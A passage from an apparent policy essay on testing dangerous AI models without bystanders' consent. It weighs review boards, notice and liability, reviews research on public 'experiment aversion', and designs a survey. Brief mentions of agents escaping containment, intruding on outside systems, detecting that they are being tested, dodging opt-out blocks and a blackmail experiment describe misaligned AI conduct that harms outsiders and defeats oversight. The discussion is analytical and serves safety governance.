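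The most serious objection is that an escaped agent can cross borders immediately. The US Congress can claim to speak for American bystanders, but not for a hospital in Brazil whose records the agent might reach. An international agreement could represent more of the people at risk, but it would take a long time to negotiate and would leave out any country that did not join.

**Independent review boards.** Medical researchers already need a board's approval before infecting anyone, and a similar board could weigh the risks of an AI test to outsiders. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something close to this for uplift studies, in which national AI safety institutes would hold researchers' plans in a secure register and arrange an independent review before any data collection. That review would cover a study's methods, but a study with excellent methods can still endanger bystanders, so the review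 would need a wider remit to protect them.

A board has expertise that most voters and legislators lack, and it can insist on a safer version of a test. But its members would probably not be the people at risk. Since AI experts tend to see less risk and more benefit in AI than the public does, a board of experts could approve tests that most bystanders would reject. Giving seats to the operators of likely targets would help, although they could not represent everyone. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because if a register hides dangerous methods from criminals, the people those methods might harm cannot see them either.

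Telling people about a test is easier than getting either kind of approval. Advance notice would let the operators of large sites watch for unusual activity, and prompt notice after an accident would let victims limit the damage.

Notice alone is the weakest substitute for consent because it doesn't let anybody refuse. If the notice is detailed and given in advance, a model with internet access might also read it and detect that it is in a test. An opt-out list, where organisations register their addresses and testers block all traffic to them, would bring notification closer to consent. The list would work well against an agent that leaves the test environment by mistake, but a model capable of breaking through containment might get around the block as well.

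**Liability and compensation.** If the developer has to pay for any damage, bystanders bear less of the cost and the developer has a reason to be careful. In Britain, liability was the most favoured response to the failures of 2026. Unlike the other substitutes, it doesn't require anyone to predict who the victims will be.

Victims can claim only for harm that they discover, however. If d is the share of break-ins that victims discover and trace to the developer, the developer should expect to pay

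d × q × H,

where q is the chance of a break-in during the test and H is the damage. In the earlier example, the expected harm from the test was $500,000. If victims trace only half of all break-ins, the developer should expect to pay $250,000 and has too little reason to be careful. This is a realistic concern, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed its models' intrusions. A court could correct the incentive by multiplying the damages by 1/d, in this case doubling them, but the victims who never found out would still get nothing.

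The deeper objection to liability is that it lets the developer impose a risk and pay for it later at a price a court sets, whereas a volunteer in a challenge trial learns the payment in advance and can turn it down. Some losses, such as a death or the exposure of medical records, also have no adequate price, and a developer can't pay out more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would solve part of this, though no insurer could cover a global catastrophe. The insurer would pay if the developer could not, and would have to estimate the danger before the test began in order to set the premium.

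## Experiments on explanation, consent and dislike of experiments

A legislative vote or a review board's approval might stand in for the consent of bystanders, but nobody knows how much either would change the public's judgement of a high-risk test, or how much explaining the trade-off would. A survey experiment could measure these effects by giving randomly assigned groups different wordings or information and comparing their answers. Random assignment means that a difference too large to be luck must come from the text.

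Most of the relevant survey experiments are about trials in medicine and public policy, which are much safer than a high-risk AI test. Some psychologists believe these surveys show experiment aversion, a tendency to rate an experiment as worse than imposing either of the policies it compares. If people react to AI the same way, they might object more to testing a model than to releasing it untested.

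### The badge and the poster

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 US residents read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters and thinks a checklist of safety precautions might help. Each person read only one version of the director's decision. In one version, the director has the checklist printed on the back of doctors' ID badges. In another, the director puts it on a poster in every room where doctors insert catheters. In the remaining versions, the director runs an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

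People rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged only 2.74, below the middle of the scale. Every patient in the experiment is treated under one of two policies that people approved of. If respondents had cared only about what happens to the patients, the experiment should have scored about 4.14, halfway between the two policies and 1.4 points higher than it did.

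The effect was smaller outside hospitals. For the design of self-driving cars, 28% objected to an experiment, compared with 11.5% and 19% for the two policies. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern for genetic testing, retirement plans, the recruitment of health workers, poverty relief and teachers' well-being. They found almost no effect for basic income, where 22% objected to the experiment and 19% to 21% to the policies.

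### Why people object

In four of the studies, the researchers classified the reasons people gave for their ratings. Among those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that the patients had not consented or been notified. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made the same complaint, although nobody asked those patients either. Many people evidently think a hospital needs permission to treat half its patients one way and half another, but not to treat them all the same way.

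Meyer and colleagues call this inconsistency a puzzle, but it is partly defensible. A director who gives everybody the badge is at least trying to do what is best for each patient, while a director who runs an experiment is also using the patients to learn something. In medical ethics, that has long been a reason to ask for consent. However, a developer who releases an untested AI model also exposes people to danger without their consent. If the public demands consent only for tests, it may hold the safer option to the stricter standard.

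A further 24% objected to the experimenting itself, using phrases such as "playing with lives" and "guinea pigs". (Opponents of the mosquito trial in Florida also used "guinea pigs".) Only one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy said anything like this. The word "experiment" appeared only in the descriptions of experiments, so the word itself may have prompted the objections. In *The E-word*, Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility with more than 1,900 Germans, 75% of whom supported trying out policies on a small scale first. Describing these trials as "experiments" to a random part of the sample made no difference to support overall.

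Meyer and colleagues also considered whether people dislike leaving treatment to chance. They described a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribe one blood-pressure drug and some another, and patients see whichever doctor is free, so chance decides the treatment even without an experiment. The gap between ratings of the experiment and the policies shrank from 0.96 to 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), so randomness may explain part of the dislike but not most. But in a repeat of the study with mobile phone users, the gap was only 0.15.

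The most direct evidence on explanation got little attention. It comes from six experiments with 1,302 people, in which some of those who read about a trial also read what it was for. In the hospital version, an added sentence said that after a year the director would treat all patients in whichever way had the highest survival rate. This made almost no difference to the ratings (0.02 standard deviations), and the uncertainty around that figure is consistent with an improvement of at most about 0.12. Simply mentioning the benefit did not persuade people, but the explanation was only one sentence long and gave no figures for lives saved or lost.

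Another 9.5% thought that the doctor or other experts already knew the right answer, or ought to. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about medical research, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking for their help in finding out. That would correct the mistake and give patients a chance to say no. But Meyer and colleagues think that experts lose some trust when they admit uncertainty, in which case telling patients could backfire.

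Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Doctors, nurses and other staff at Geisinger, a large American health system, disliked the experiments about as much as laypeople did. These findings give some reason to doubt that AI developers could remove objections to their tests by teaching the public how testing works.

### The dispute over the worst policy

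The strongest criticism came from Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), who had reached the opposite conclusion in their own work on experiments by companies. *Experimentation Aversion* gives an example in which 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts. If a cook serves everybody a dairy dessert, 30% object, and the same is true of a peanut dessert. If the cook assigns the two desserts at random, 60% object, even though nobody is against experiments themselves.

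On this view, the experiment should be compared with whichever policy each person likes less. Meyer's studies didn't allow this comparison because each person rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated it. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the scenarios and found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings. They then paired Meyer's original respondents so that the pairs had the same correlation, and took the lower rating in each pair. This "worst policy" averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48, so the aversion had disappeared.

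Dietvorst and colleagues left out the hospital checklist and blood-pressure drug scenarios, which they thought had a different flaw. In the checklist experiment, the director knows about both the badge and the poster but withholds one of them from each patient for no stated reason, which may lead to deaths. A reader told only about the badge has no reason to think of this. Similarly, the doctor in the drug experiment may be running an illegal trial. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people object to the policies inside an experiment, or to what its description reveals, and that an organisation can avoid trouble by testing only policies that people find acceptable.

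Meyer's team denied that their analysis had a problem, then collected the missing data in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), in which 1,955 people saw all three options on one page and rated each one. The table gives the average ratings for three of the five scenarios, with Meyer's earlier figures for two of them.

| Scenario | Who rated the options | Policy A | Policy B | Each person's lower-rated policy | Experiment |
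|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | Separate groups | 3.93 | 4.35 | Not measured | 2.74 |
| Hospital checklist | The same people | 3.85 | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.33 |
| Self-driving cars | Separate groups | 4.20 | 3.98 | Not measured | 3.51 |
| Self-driving cars | The same people | 3.67 | 3.94 | 3.31 | 3.62 |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | The same people | 3.96 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.47 |

In the hospital scenario, the experiment scored below even the less popular policy, as it did in three of the other four scenarios. This is a demanding test because taking the lower of two ratings also captures careless low answers, which reduces that average. The dessert argument can't explain this result. Anyone who sees all three options also knows that the director could have chosen either policy, which weakens the complaint about what the experiment reveals.

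In the self-driving car scenario, the only one close to AI, people liked the experiment more than whichever policy they liked less, as Dietvorst and colleagues claimed. Heck and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Across the five scenarios, 44% of people ranked the experiment as the worst option and 37% ranked it as the best. If everyone had ranked the three options at random, both figures would have been 33%, so both rankings were more common than expected by chance, though the best ranking only slightly. In the walk-in clinic scenario, 59% thought the experiment was the best choice even though its average rating was the lowest, so the people who disliked it must have disliked it strongly.

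The next challenge came from *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023). Mažar and two colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark repeated one of the original studies and added six variations. The repeat produced experiment aversion again, but the variations mostly did not, and the team concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. One of them, Panagiotis Mitkidis, had thought the effect worth checking because officials who believed in it might impose policies untested or run their experiments in secret (Aarhus BSS, *Researchers dismantle research bomb*).

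Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the variations changed too much at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor, rated each on six questions instead of one, and read about past actions instead of present ones. Some of the six measures showed aversion and others did not. Participants may also have got bored with the long descriptions. Bas and colleagues are right that nobody can tell which change made the difference. But an effect that depends on such details is a poor basis for predicting reactions to something as different as an AI test.

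Publicity about research doesn't seem to reduce the aversion either. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians between August 2020 and February 2021, when trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines were in the news every day. Laypeople were no less averse to the checklist and drug experiments than before the pandemic. Across scenarios, 28% to 57% of participants rated the experiment below both alternatives, and 6% to 35% rated it above both.

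In some situations, a sizeable minority would rather see an untested policy imposed on everyone than a trial to find out which policy works. This finding looks secure, since even the sceptics reproduced it, but how far it extends is much less certain. It also applies only loosely to high-risk AI tests. Experiment aversion is an objection to comparing two things that people accept, whereas many people would object to a model with its safeguards off and a live internet connection even if nobody called it an experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues advise leaving out whatever people object to, but AI testers can't follow that advice because they need to study the dangerous condition.

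### Moral judgement and actual choice

All of these studies asked how appropriate a decision was. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, suspected that people who find an experiment morally dubious might choose it anyway. They gave 600 Germans two of six scenarios each and randomly varied the question. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, 28% picked the experiment, compared with 44% when asked which option a policymaker should choose and 42% when asked what they would do themselves.

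One scenario concerned a real German programme that gives poor households vouchers to replace old refrigerators. Officials could send a letter stressing what a household would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside the refrigerator, or run an experiment that assigned households to one of the two methods at random. Only 39% of respondents thought the experiment was morally best, but 69% wanted a policymaker to run it.

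The researchers then told 500 other people that they would pick one person's answer at random and apply it to 200 actual households. This time 72% chose the experiment, even though they could also have left the programme as it was. Among 75 officials and charity workers who deal with such programmes, 67% also chose the experiment.

Money was probably not the main reason participants favored the experiment, though it may have played a part. An experiment would help them predict how well each method worked, and they could earn more by doing so if they were invited to a later session. But raising the chance of an invitation from 10% to 90% made no significant difference. A more serious limit is that a reminder in a refrigerator puts nobody at risk. In the genetic testing scenario, which participants found the most morally charged, only 8% called the experiment morally best.

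A survey on AI tests should ask whether the test should go ahead. That question measures acceptance, while a question about moral appropriateness invites people to report only their qualms. The choice of question can turn a minority into a majority, as it did with the refrigerators.

Surveys that ask about support tend to match the findings of Chlond and colleagues. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2025) found that Dutch voters strongly support policy experiments, particularly when they have no firm view of the policy. Politicians may not realise this. When the researchers told some politicians that voters liked experiments more than the politicians had thought, those politicians became more favourable to experiments. A misleading poll about AI testing could presumably make officials less favourable to it.

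*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports that Americans continued to support policy experiments after learning that one had produced poor results, but thought less of the competence and integrity of the institutions responsible. Explaining the value of learning from unexpected findings restored part of the lost trust. An AI agent breaking into somebody's computer would be much worse than a programme failing to work, however, and the same explanation might sound like an excuse from the company responsible for the agent.

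### Reading and hearing about AI

Information can change what people believe about AI testing within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, which either described the AI in human terms ("how they think") or avoided them ("the mechanisms behind them"). A separate group of 97 read warnings about catastrophic risk, including Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment.

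The human terms made no detectable difference to what people thought testing could achieve, but the warnings did. Average belief in the power of testing fell by 0.32 on a five-point scale, from 2.17 to 1.85, among people who read the warnings. It rose by 0.13 to 0.27 among people who read the neutral articles, depending on the version.

The questions before and after were not the same. Beforehand, people said how far testing could eliminate flaws, stop a system from being hacked and prevent harm to people. Afterwards, they said how far it could prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. A change within one group might therefore only mean that the second set of questions was easier or harder to agree with. But every group got the same two sets, so comparing the groups removes the problem. The neutral readers rose by about 0.18 on average, which gives

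effect of the warnings = −0.32 − 0.18 = −0.50,

or half a point. (The researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, and lost 10% of the neutral readers but only 3% of the others, so the groups may have differed slightly.)

The same articles that make the danger of AI vivid also seem to make people doubt that testing can do much about it, and people who expect little from a test have little reason to accept its risks. Fear of AI may therefore not make people more willing to accept dangerous tests. The survey had no question about permitting a test, so it is unknown whether the fear or the doubt would have more influence.

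Listening to an argument can also change people's views, though the best-known recent figure overstates the effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Existential risk here means the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

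People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians of 50% and 70% are the midpoints of those two. If a few people move to the next range, the median can shift by a whole range. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both times did not change their answer. The participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already thought that the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

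People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates more often than self-described experts did. Of the 15 people in the first group, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the common-sense idea that newcomers are easier to persuade. Nearly everybody is a newcomer to high-risk AI tests, so an explanation, whether fair or slanted, could have a large effect on acceptance.

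### A survey experiment for high-risk AI tests

A survey experiment on AI could vary three features at random: whether respondents get an explanation of the trade-off, who bears the risk, and whether representatives of those people have agreed. Each respondent would read one short scenario. Here is a draft of one version, using the same invented risks as the earlier examples:

> A company has built an AI model that can write and run computer programs, and plans to release it to the public. The company first wants to test whether the model can break into computer systems, so that it can fix any problems. For this test, it would turn off the model's safeguards and connect the model to the internet. The model could then expose the private records of 1,000 customers of an unrelated business. Independent experts put the chance of this happening during the test at 1 in 100. They put the chance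 that the model will expose the same records after release at 4 in 100 if the company skips the test and 1 in 100 if it does the test first. The total chance is therefore about 2 in 100 with the test and 4 in 100 without it. The company has not asked these customers, or anyone who represents them, about the test. Would you let the company run this test? (Yes / No / Don't know)

The other versions replace one or more of these parts:

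| Feature | Half of respondents read | The other half read |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The experts' estimates | A passage of the same length on practical details, such as how many days the test lasts and who keeps the notes |
| Who bears the risk | Customers of an unconnected business | The company's own employees |
| Agreement | The company has not asked these people or anyone who represents them | Representatives elected by these people have read the plan and agreed to it |

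Three features with two options each make eight versions. The passage on practical details is included because a group that reads more may answer differently just from spending longer on the subject. *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards*, a guide to designing such studies, recommends giving the comparison group its own information in experiments like this one.

Every version mentions the danger and the purpose of the test. Surveys about challenge trials and AI safeguards have shown that people react strongly to whichever facts are mentioned, so the explanation should add only how large the risks of the test and of release are, and how they compare. Half of those who get the explanation could read the estimate for the test first, and the other half the estimates for release, in case the order matters.

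Comparing bystanders with employees allows a survey to change who bears the risk while keeping consent, the harm and the number of people the same, because employees can be at risk with or without their agreement. Volunteers have agreed by definition, so comparing them with bystanders would change both who bears the risk and whether they consented.

Agreement by elected representatives could raise acceptance for the wrong reason, if respondents take it as a sign that the test is safer rather than fairer to run. Researchers could check by asking respondents afterwards how likely they think an accident is. Respondents who received the explanation already have the experts' figures, so they have less need to infer the danger from the representatives' decision. If agreement raises acceptance as much among them as among other respondents, fairness is more likely to be the reason.

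The final question asks what the respondent would do, for the reason the refrigerator study suggests. Unlike in that study, the choice cannot be real, because nobody will let a random member of the public authorise a dangerous test. The "don't know" option matters because many people will be forming an opinion on the spot. The researchers could put the same scenario to some of them a month later to see how many give the same answer. They should also ask comprehension questions, but only after the main question, and should keep people who fail them in the main analysis. The version with the figures is harder to follow, so excluding those people would remove more from one group than from the other and spoil the random assignment.

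A ninth group could read that the company will release the model without any test, and say whether they would allow the release. If more people would allow the release than the test, that would show experiment aversion. This would matter for AI policy because, by the experts' figures, the release is twice as dangerous as the test.

### How many people it would take

Small effects need large samples. Suppose that 50% of people would let the company run the test without the explanation and 55% would with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a survey would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people in each group is then

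n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Putting in the figures gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The survey would need about 3,120 people in all. This one sample can test all three features, because every respondent counts towards each of them. With 390 people in each of the eight versions, 1,560 would read the explanation and 1,560 would not, and the sample would also divide evenly by who bears the risk and by whether anyone agreed. Testing three features makes a false positive more likely, and a stricter threshold to allow for this would raise the total to about 4,200.

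It is harder to measure whether one feature changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction, than to measure the effect of one feature. For example, explaining the trade-off might raise acceptance by 7.5 points when employees bear the risk but by only 2.5 points when outsiders do, an interaction of 5 points. To estimate it, researchers have to compare four groups instead of two, and each group has only half as many people. Each of these changes doubles the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, so researchers need a sample four times as large to get the same precision.

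| What the survey should detect | People in each group compared | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference between 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |
| A difference between 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| An interaction of 5 points | 3,120 | 12,480 |

Five points is a sensible target. Tripling the number of lives saved moved support for COVID-19 challenge trials by only a few points, so a sample of 770 could easily miss a real and useful effect of explanation. The interaction is arguably the most important thing to measure, because an explanation that persuades people only when somebody else's employees are at risk would not help to justify endangering the public. Dropping the agreement feature wouldn't reduce the number of respondents needed for this interaction, so researchers who can't afford 12,480 would do better to keep all three features, register the three simple comparisons in advance, and treat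 any interaction in a smaller sample as something to test further.
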